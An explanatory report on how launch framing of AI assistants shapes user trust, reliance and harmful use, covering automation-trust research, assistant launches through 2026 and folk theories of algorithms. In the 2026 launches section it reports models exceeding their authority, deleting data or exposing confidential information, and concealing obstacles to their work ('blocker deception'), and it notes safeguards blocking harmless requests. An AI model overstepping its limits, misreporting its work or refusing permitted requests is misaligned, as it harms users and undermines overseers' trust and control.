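# How the Introduction of an AI Assistant Shapes Later Trust, Reliance and Misuse

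## What is launch framing, and what would miscalibrated trust look like?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Most people have learned something about an assistant before they first use it, perhaps from an advertisement, a news story or a colleague's complaints. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether these early impressions affect how much people later trust the assistant, how readily they act on its answers, and whether some deliberately use it to cause harm. Much of their vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, where operators also had to depend on machines they could not fully inspect.

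Launch framing is whatever a person hears, reads or sees about a system before or at first use. It includes the name, the claims in the launch announcement, comparisons with other systems, the tone of the writing, and the text on the landing page and in the interface. The company writes only part of it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark scores, leaderboard rankings and a colleague's recommendation alongside launch posts. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) adds press coverage and broad cultural stories about AI, hopeful or alarming, which people bring to a first conversation.

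Word of mouth can be enough to change behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which later researchers still take their definitions, describes an experiment on warning signals. People respond more slowly to an alarm that often goes off for no reason, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown.

Launch framing, such as a landing page that describes an assistant as witty, is separate from how the assistant behaves in use, such as the jokes it makes in its tenth message. In real products the two usually occur together, because a company that advertises a witty assistant also tends to train it to joke, so a user's later trust could come from either. To separate the two, Morabito and colleagues showed some participants a landing page for one model while connecting them to another, so that the same model had a flattering introduction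 for some people and an unflattering one for others. An earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues on predicting the outcomes of speed dates, summarised in *First Impressions* (2026), found that trust depended on both the accuracy people read about and the accuracy they saw for themselves.

Take an invented assistant named Marlow. Its makers could introduce it in any of these ways without changing a line of its code:

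- Playful framing presents it as fun, witty, rebellious or a toy: "Marlow failed charm school and has opinions about your playlist."
- Expert framing, or oracle framing, presents it as an authority that knows the answers: "Ask Marlow and get what a specialist would tell you."
- Companion framing presents it as a social partner with feelings or intentions: "Marlow missed you and wants to hear about the interview."
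- Tool framing presents it as an instrument for the user's own tasks: "Marlow drafts, sorts and summarises the text you give it."

Real launches mix these framings freely, sometimes within one sentence, but each gives readers different information. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The expert sentence makes a claim about performance, while the tool sentence is mostly about purpose. The companion sentence suggests goodwill, which Lee and See also place under purpose, although a machine has only the purposes its designers gave it. The playful sentence gives almost no information, so people must rely on guesses or on folk theories, the informal explanations of a system that its users piece together.

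Early trust can rest on little evidence. In one study that Lee and See discuss, operators started out with a high level of trust in an automatic controller based on a written description of its purpose, before they had any record of its performance.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system produces. They take this distinction from a standard model in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or may doubt the autopilot but use it anyway because they doubt their own skill more.

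A small interview study shows how much trust and reliance can differ. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for an hour or more each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a human source and one from an AI, some correct and some containing errors. They saw the pairs first without labels, then with true or swapped labels. They said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI despite trusting it less. One student called it "terrible at math" but still described it as the only option at two in the morning. Another knew it made mistakes but used it "way more than I probably should" because they could consult it privately.

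A study of eight students from one discipline cannot show how common this is. Pal and colleagues also inferred reliance from what the students said they preferred and did, rather than counting how often they acted on an AI answer. But the study does show that a person can have understandable reasons for relying heavily on an AI they trust little, and that making the AI more accurate, or more honest about its errors, might not change those reasons.

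A much larger survey, of programmers, gave similar results. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a report by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow on its survey of more than 49,000 developers, describes rising use and falling trust. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily and another 17.7% weekly, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. The shares who used the tools at least weekly and who distrusted them add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a tenth did both. That need not be a mistake, because developers can run the code to see whether it works, and can use a tool without accepting its output.

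### Two meanings of "misuse"

Psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of the engineering company Honeywell gave the field its best-known terms in 1997. They defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result.

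Lee and See give an example of each of the two user errors, and in neither did the users mean any harm. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

In public debate about AI, "misuse" usually means deliberately using an assistant to do harm, such as writing scam messages or harassing a classmate. A fraudster who checks every line of a fake invoice is misusing the assistant in this sense, but not in the 1997 sense that applies to the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. In this report, over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, and harmful use means deliberate use to hurt, deceive or provoke. Whether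 an introduction can invite harmful use is a separate question from whether it raises or lowers trust.

Parasuraman and Riley's scheme has no term for marketing. The closest is "abuse", which covers decisions that other people make before anyone uses the system and that contribute to users' errors. Fabes and colleagues, who restate the scheme for chatbots, describe abuse as deploying automation in ways that exceed what users can effectively monitor or manage.

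### What calibrated trust looks like

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short. Reliance can also be well or poorly matched to capability. For example, suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two people decide which to accept.

| | User A | User B |
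|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 4 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 75% | 20% |
| Under-reliance (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | 25% |

Which of them does better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. User A accepts 20 more right answers than User B, but also 11 more wrong ones. If an accepted right answer is worth one unit and a rejected answer is worth nothing, A does better as long as each accepted wrong answer does less than about 1.8 units of damage (20 divided by 11). A's habits are therefore fine for dinner ideas but reckless for drug doses.

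Telling A to trust the assistant less would not be enough. Suppose A responds by accepting only 64 answers, the same number as B, but picks them at random. A then accepts about 51 right answers and 13 wrong ones, while B accepts 60 right and 4 wrong. B still does much better because B can tell good answers from bad. Telling B to trust the assistant more has a similar problem, since the extra answers B accepts may be wrong. Even someone who accepts exactly 80 answers in 100, which looks like a perfect match with an accuracy of 80%, will act on about 16 wrong ones if they choose at random.

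Lee and See therefore argue that trust should have resolution and specificity as well as the right average level. Resolution means that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the whole system. Someone who relies on Marlow to shorten an email but checks every legal citation it supplies has specific trust. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

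The right level of trust also changes as the assistant changes. Suppose a new version gets 95 answers right out of 100 while both users keep their old rates of acceptance. B now rejects about 24 right answers to avoid fewer than three of the wrong ones that A accepts. A's readiness to accept answers gives better results unless a mistake does more than about 8.6 units of harm, up from the old threshold of 1.8. A first impression that was accurate at launch can therefore be out of date a year later, even if nobody misled the user, and scepticism that once made sense can lead the user to reject too many right answers.

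Better models do not eliminate the problem, however. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the errors of more capable systems are harder to detect because the surrounding output is more convincing. In the example, A's over-reliance might then rise from 75% towards 100% even as the number of wrong answers falls.

### How researchers measure reliance

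Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they should not measure reliance that way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and concludes that ratings of trust or confidence do not reveal whether someone accepts the right advice and rejects the wrong advice. Simple behavioural counts can mislead too. The agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's, is 95% for User A and 64% for User B, but these figures do not show which of the AI's errors each user accepted. The agreement fraction also counts people as relying on the AI when they would have given the same answer without it.

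For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments used a procedure with two or more steps. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide whether to change their answer. This lets researchers count how often people switch. They can also check separately whether people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and whether they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

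Comparing percentages across studies still requires care, because researchers divide by different totals. In the table above, over-reliance is the number of wrong answers a user accepted divided by all the wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis give one formula that counts only the cases in which a person dropped a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one, and divides them by all the cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. If User A had at first disagreed with the assistant 40 times and had dropped a correct answer in 10 of those cases, A's over-reliance would be 25% by that formula and 75% by the table's.

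These measures work poorly for conversations with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such measures assume a single decision with a known right answer, while people talk to chatbots over many turns, keep half of a suggested paragraph, or ask for relationship advice. For writing, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring how closely the finished text resembles the AI's suggestions. This shows how much of the AI's text a person used, but not whether using it was a good idea. Researchers can also plant errors and see who catches them, or record whether people open the sources an assistant cites.

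### From introduction to outcome

Together, these distinctions give a chain that studies can test, in which an introduction changes what people believe about a system, the belief changes their trust, trust changes their reliance, and reliance changes the outcome. Any one of these effects can be absent even when the others occur.

People may skim a landing page or discount it as advertising, which is why Morabito and colleagues made participants pass a short check on its contents before they began. Someone may believe that an assistant is accurate and still not trust it because they suspect the company's motives. People who do trust it may still not rely on it if they are more confident in their own ability than in the assistant's; Lee and See report that such operators tend to keep manual control. And relying on the assistant does no damage when its answer happens to be right.

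*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment based on Fitts' law, a standard model of how quickly people can point at a target. An "AI-assisted" label raised participants' expectations, but it changed neither their measured performance nor how demanding and usable they found the system. Measuring only expectations or only performance would have missed this difference.

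Outcomes also change beliefs, because people who rely on a system see how it performs and can correct a mistaken first impression. People put off by the introduction may never use the system enough to do this, so their distrust can last even if the system is good. Overselling can also lead to disuse. Lee and See cite evidence that people who expect perfect automation may abandon it once they see it fail. An inflated introduction can therefore produce over-reliance in one user and under-reliance in another, or first one and then the other in the same person.

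## How have AI assistants been introduced to the public?

Companies have presented AI assistants as experiments, tools, companions and experts, and in Grok's case as a joker. The table gives the main framing of each launch, but the labels are approximate because most launches mix several. "Experiment" covers products whose makers mainly asked the public to help test them.

| Date | Assistant | Main framing at launch |
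|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Siri (Apple) | Tool |
| November 2014 | Alexa (Amazon) | Tool |
| 2017 | Replika (Luka) | Companion |
| September 2022 | Character.AI | Companion, playful |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Experiment |
| February 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Tool, expert |
| March 2023 | Bard (Google) | Experiment |
| November 2023 | Grok (xAI) | Playful |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Companion, tool |
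| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Expert |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 (Google) | Expert, tool |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Expert |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Tool, expert |

### Before ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the early chatbot ELIZA in an academic paper in 1966. In its best-known form, the program imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum explained its rules in detail and hoped readers who understood them would stop finding the program impressive.

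Apple and Amazon sold their voice assistants as a way to get chores done. Apple presented Siri as an assistant that could send messages and set reminders, and labelled it a beta, an unfinished version for testing. Amazon introduced Alexa as the voice of a loudspeaker that played music and read the news. Apple's writers also gave Siri comic replies to silly questions, which people discovered after buying it as a tool.

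Replika's makers have advertised their app, in which each user talks with one artificial friend, as "the AI companion who cares." Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters and imitations of real people. Its designers put a line in the chat window reminding users that everything the characters say is made up. A user could see that reminder on the same screen as a message in which the character professed affection.

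### ChatGPT, its first rivals and Grok

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and said it wanted to learn about the system's "strengths and weaknesses" from users. The announcement listed five limitations. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, could change its answer when a user rephrased the question, was wordy, guessed at what people meant instead of asking, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI said wrong answers were hard to fix, partly because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

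The same post was partly promotional. OpenAI wrote that the dialogue format allowed ChatGPT to admit mistakes and challenge false premises. As an example, it showed ChatGPT objecting to a question that assumed Columbus came to the US in 2015, while an older model accepted the premise.

Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. Ten days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness" and that relying on it for anything important was a mistake. Both statements fit the launch post, in which OpenAI asked for reports of problems it did not yet know about. But OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made things up and stood to benefit from presenting it modestly, so these statements may not fully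 explain why it did.

Microsoft and Google followed within months. In February 2023 Microsoft presented Bing Chat as a "copilot for the web" that would give complete answers with links to sources, though the interface included a notice that "surprises and mistakes" were possible. Google announced Bard that same week as an experimental service and opened it to the public in March. Google's promotional material for Bard included an answer from it with a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope.

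xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a very different tone. It modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science-fiction series. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company advertised a "rebellious streak," told people who hate humour not to use it, and promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Microsoft had introduced its chatbot Tay in a similarly cheeky style in 2016, and withdrew it within a day after users drew abuse out of it.

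Further down, the Grok announcement read much like any other company's. xAI said it wanted Grok to be a "powerful research assistant" and published benchmark scores showing it ahead of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. It also reported a hand-graded test on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, in which Grok scored 59% and GPT-4 scored 68%. xAI called Grok "a very early beta product" near the top of the post, but the plainer warning that the model could still produce false or contradictory information came much later. Fortune (2023) instead opened its report with the joke warning about people who hate humour, which it called unusual.

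### From a friendly voice to an expert

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, it put more emphasis on what talking to the assistant felt like. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) described the model as a step towards "much more natural human-computer interaction." It reported that the model could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person in conversation, though a fast reply can still be wrong. In OpenAI's demonstrations the voice laughed and sang, and on launch day Altman posted the single word "her," the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Some press coverage was just as enthusiastic, such as The Independent's *OpenAI unveils 'magic' new AI that can see, hear and speak*.

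Most people could not yet use the new voice mode they had heard about. OpenAI released the text and image features first, and most paying subscribers did not get the voice mode until September.

Fifteen months after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI mainly compared its new model, GPT-5, to an expert. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman telling journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic." OpenAI also advertised "the best answer, every time," which implies that no answer will be wrong. On the same day, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) described the model to business customers as a step towards "placing intelligence at the center of every business."

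Even honesty about limits could become a selling point. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* (2025) told readers that the model indicates when it lacks an answer instead of inventing one. In 2022 OpenAI had listed invented answers first among ChatGPT's limitations. OpenAI still warned users, in small print under the chat box, that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that they should check important information.

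OpenAI did not emphasize the expert framing for long. In November 2025 it presented GPT-5.1 as warmer and more conversational. Less than a month later it launched GPT-5.2 and promoted it with results on professional tasks in law, accounting and finance (Fortune, 2025). Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that autumn could have seen the same product presented as an expert, then as a friendlier conversationalist, then as a tool for office work.

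### The launches of 2026

Anthropic introduced its most capable models with a warning that people might misuse them. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that a public version followed in less than three months. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this version, Fable 5, exceeded every model it had made generally available, and that without safeguards people could use it to cause serious damage. It added that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, though they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

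This kind of warning is about harmful use, so readers learn little from it about how often an ordinary answer will be wrong. They may even take it as a further claim that the model is powerful, since only a capable model could do so much damage.

By November the emphasis had moved to technical feats. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described models for "the most daunting technical challenges" and reported that they had solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It covered the misuse safeguards in the next paragraph. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* introduced the same release by comparing it to a senior colleague.

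When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it asked customers for a different kind of trust. It had presented GPT-5 as a model that knew the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* told customers they could now "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment." The company called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model," where "aligned" roughly means that it does what people intend. To support the claim, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

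OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

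OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical safety-test report dated the same day as the launch, gave a more cautious account. It has a chapter on hallucinations (invented facts), another on how well people can monitor the model, and a section on deceiving users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported both the launch claims and a warning from OpenAI's own researchers that the most capable systems were becoming harder to monitor.

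A week later, in a follow-up for business customers also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI promised "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" but also described settings that make the assistant ask for approval before consequential actions. It suggested that teams start with limited access and expand it over time, and it left Astra switched off by default for large organisations. OpenAI also said that, in an internal test, Astra had produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or exposing confidential information, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the older model's rate, a manager cannot work out how often to expect such outcomes.

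OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 in November under the heading "A new standard for professional work." *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended Astra for a customer's hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. It also disclosed that in two of OpenAI's tests, the new models had more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives this problem its own section, with the blunter title "Blocker Deception."

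Google made four announcements about Gemini 4 in seven weeks. On September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a model for coding, office work and cyber defence as the "next era of frontier intelligence." Only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it at first, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). When Google opened Argon to everyone on October 13, a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) had the subtitle "Built to solve your hardest problems." Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called a different version "our strongest model." On November 18, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) offered similar intelligence at a lower cost.

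### Why real launches are hard to use as evidence

If a researcher found that people accepted more of ChatGPT's answers in late 2025 than in late 2022, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was OpenAI's framing or the product itself. OpenAI had moved from describing a research preview to describing PhD-level expertise, which could have increased trust. It had also replaced the underlying model several times, so people might have accepted more answers because more of them were right. The same difficulty applies to GPT-6 Astra. A customer who delegated more work to it may have believed the announcement, or may have noticed that the new model overstepped less often.

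The users change as well. In a hypothetical example, programmers accept 20% of an assistant's wrong answers and everyone else accepts 50%. If programmers make up 80% of users at launch, and every user sees the same number of wrong answers, users overall accept 26% of them. A few years later, the company advertises the assistant as an expert, and programmers make up only 30% of a much larger user base. Users overall now accept 41% of the wrong answers, although neither group has become more trusting.

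Companies also choose framings to suit their products. If OpenAI called ChatGPT a preview partly because it knew about the flaws, then modest wording will tend to accompany unreliable systems. Researchers comparing launches could then attribute distrust to the wording when the flaws had caused it.

It is also often unclear what a given user read or which version they tried. Someone who learned about Grok from the first lines of Fortune's report saw the joke, while someone who finished xAI's post also saw the exam results and the warning about false information. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that early testers had complained of unproductive loops and tasks abandoned too soon, but OpenAI believed that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, people who read those testers' reviews learned about a slightly different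 model from the one they could use.

A few launches come closer to an experiment. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model under two names, but they have different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to approved organisations. When Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, English-speaking users of the free version kept the model they already had. But Google released a new phone app the same day, which brought in new users and a new way of using the assistant. Morabito and colleagues avoided this kind of confounding by swapping landing pages.

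## How do people decide what an opaque system is and does?

Companies say little at launch about how an assistant works, and most users would not read a full explanation. Users want to know roughly what will happen when they ask it for something, so they build a folk theory from an advertisement, a friend's remark, a comparison with a familiar device and whatever happened the last time they tried it. Researchers first studied such theories about older, simpler technologies, including the household thermostat.

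### The thermostat

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) described two ways Americans understood their thermostats. In the feedback theory, the thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setting. This is roughly correct. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the furnace give out more heat. This is wrong for an ordinary furnace, which runs at a constant rate, so setting the dial to 85°F will not bring a cold house to 68°F any sooner.

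Kempton interviewed 12 people in Michigan in detail. One of them, Bill, called himself "ignorant" about thermostats but gave a complete theory of how they work. He compared the lever to a car's accelerator, and thought taps and electric mixers worked the same way. If he came home cold, he might turn the heat up high for a while and then down. Two of the 12 held this valve theory in full, and at least three more held part of it. Kempton combined these interviews with two other small studies and estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the theory.

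Hourly records from houses in New Jersey suggest that the theory also affects behaviour. In one house, somebody changed the thermostat setting almost every waking hour, as if trying to balance the heat by hand. But Kempton could not interview that family, and acknowledged that a quarrel over the temperature could have produced the same pattern.

People keep the valve theory partly because it often leads them to good decisions. It correctly implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, which gives them a reason to turn the heat down at night. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in doing this, because the furnace would only have to reheat the house in the morning. The husband had the better theory of the thermostat but reached the wrong conclusion because he ignored the heat that a warm house loses overnight.

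The valve theory is also hard to dislodge. During the interview, Bill worked out part of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night. He decided that their thermostat must be a more sophisticated kind. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people said they had repeatedly failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory. Kempton suggested that they had tried to correct a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory that already worked well enough.

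### Facebook's hidden filter

Facebook's News Feed gave users few signs that an algorithm was choosing which of their friends' posts to show them. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and income. They asked each person whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Of the 40, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left out any posts. When these people missed a post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

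Participants who knew about Facebook's filter were more active than those who didn't, visiting about 27 times a day on average compared with seven, but they had not been on the site noticeably longer and did not have noticeably more friends. All of those who knew had tried to adjust their feeds. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reaches. Only three people had heard about it from others or from the news. Being more active may have made people aware of the filter, but the reverse is also possible, since someone who knows about a filter has more reason to change the settings.

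The researchers then showed participants up to a week of everything their friends had recently posted, next to what Facebook had selected. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had misjudged friends whose posts Facebook had hidden. Most of the 11 had assumed these friends never posted. The woman whose words gave the paper its title had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign that they were not close.

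Many participants were angry at first, but 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter during the session, often because the hidden posts turned out to be dull. When participants could rearrange their feeds, they moved an average of only 17% of the posts between "shown" and "hidden". They were less happy with Facebook's choice of people, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category.

Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 83% of them said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some now sorted posts by date, while others liked posts more carefully because they expected each "like" to affect what they saw next. Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Six were less satisfied, and the woman from the title had stopped using Facebook, writing "I felt like I was being lied to." These reports suggest that correcting a folk theory can affect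 people for months. However, the study had no comparison group, a quarter of the participants did not reply, and the email itself gave examples of changes people might have made.

People who know that a filter exists still have to guess how it works. A companion paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), identified ten folk theories in interviews with 40 Facebook users. Some users thought Facebook favoured the people and topics they had engaged with before, some thought it tried to balance different kinds of friends or posts, and some thought its choices were random.

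People act on these guesses. One participant whom Eslami and colleagues interviewed in 2015 ignored certain friends so that Facebook would show fewer of their posts. The researchers also cite a study of teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook promoted commercial words.

### Rumours, friends and buttons

People can form a theory of a feature before anyone has used it. On 5 February 2016, BuzzFeed reported that Twitter would stop showing tweets in chronological order and let an algorithm arrange them. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Twitter had announced no such change, and *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) calls the report false. According to Know Your Meme, Twitter did add an algorithmic timeline later that month, but as an option. The researchers analysed 102,827 English-language tweets from the days after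 the report, coding about 10,000 by hand and training software to classify the rest.

Most of the objections were that the change would break something users expected of Twitter. Few users explained how the algorithm would choose tweets, and most wrote about it as an outside force that would change the site. Those with a more detailed theory also tended to make more specific complaints. These users responded to a news report that was wrong on its main point as if it were a launch announcement. However, people who post under a hashtag like #RIPTwitter are not typical users, and their tweets do not show whether they went on to use Twitter less.

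DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter to find out where their theories came from (*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, 2018). Participants arranged cards to show what they thought decided who saw their posts, and explained where each idea came from. Almost all (89%) drew on what they had seen on the platform itself. Half combined this with outside sources such as friends, partners and magazine articles. Internet skills were above average among people who relied only on the platform and below average among those who relied only on outside sources.

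Some participants inferred how the system worked from its interface. One thought the subject of a post must affect its ranking, because Facebook offered a button for hiding similar content. By the same reasoning, a user who sees a "sources" button in a chatbot might conclude that every answer has a source.

People can become sure of a guess about a system when someone else agrees with it. One participant had long suspected that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, and became sure when her boyfriend, who had read the same thing in a Reddit post, agreed. She may well have been right, but she could have become sure of a false belief in the same way.

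The interviewers also handed out extra cards naming other possible factors, to see whether people would change their minds. They judged 61% of the theories to be flexible and 29% rigid, and could not classify the rest. People with rigid theories mostly relied on their own observations. People with flexible theories may have changed their minds only temporarily, as Bill did when he worked out the feedback theory for Kempton and then forgot it.

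### What people compare AI to

Bill's theory came from an analogy with a car, and people also use analogies to describe AI. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked thousands of people for metaphors describing Facebook's feed and Twitter. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). After removing answers that resembled ChatGPT's own, they sorted most of the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups.

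People compared AI to many things, most often a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Smaller groups compared it to a child, a genie, a teacher or a god. Only 0.5% compared it to a thief, and most of them thought AI stole other people's work.

The researchers also used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to call AI a teacher, friend or assistant and less likely to call it a computer or a search engine. The survey sampled new people each month, so it tracks the population and cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. It also cannot show whether advertising, news coverage or better chatbots caused the shift.

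Age, gender, race, date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the differences in how much people trusted AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who described AI as warm and competent trusted it more, as did those who compared it to a brain or a god, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. But someone may call AI a teacher because they already find it helpful. Everyone also answered the metaphor question first, which may have influenced their answers about trust. The survey did not measure reliance, so it cannot show whether people who call AI a god accept more of its wrong answers.

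The search-engine group and a "library" group (5%) together made up about 14% of the metaphors, which gives only a rough idea of how many adults think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. The true share could be much higher, because each person gave only one metaphor, and someone who chose "assistant" may imagine an assistant who looks things up. It could also be lower, because people may compare AI to Google without thinking that the two work alike.

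Like the valve theory, the lookup theory is useful but partly wrong. A language model on its own composes an answer piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training. Many chatbots can also search the web, so sometimes they do look things up. For a well-known fact, the user gets the right answer either way. When there is nothing to find, a database search would return no results, but a language model may produce a convincing title for a book that does not exist. Someone who holds the lookup theory has little reason to suspect this, because they assume such an exact title must have come from somewhere.

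### Theories about the company and the machine

People also have theories about who is behind a chatbot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to start booking a hotel through Google's Gemini and through ChatGPT, and then to draw where their personal information went. Their drawings of Gemini differed widely:

- Four people thought Gemini did most of the work and passed information to Google. Their trust in Google did not carry over to Gemini.
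- Four saw Gemini as a window through which they dealt with Google, and extended their trust in Google to it.
- Four saw Gemini and Google as the same thing. One trusted Gemini because Google was familiar, while another distrusted it because of Google's record on privacy.
- Nine thought Gemini dealt directly with the booking service, and left Google out of the picture.

All 21 participants drew the last of these arrangements for ChatGPT and left out its maker, OpenAI. They also tended to trust ChatGPT's booking system more than Google's, although Wang and colleagues note that users generally trust a company's own services more than those of outside firms. ChatGPT's bookings went through Expedia, a well-known travel site, which may account for some of that trust. The participants were also judging whether their data was safe, not whether an answer was correct. Still, some of them used the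 name "Google" to decide whether to trust Gemini, while others drew nothing from it, so the same brand name in a launch announcement can have quite different effects.

Experts have folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers, like ordinary users, treat one true fact about these systems as the whole story.

| Misconception | What is true | What it leaves out |
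|---|---|---|
| AI is just autocomplete | Models first learn by predicting the next piece of text | Further training, search and other tools change what the finished product can do |
| AI gives the average of the internet | Models learn general patterns from a vast amount of text | Different prompts and settings can produce unusual answers |
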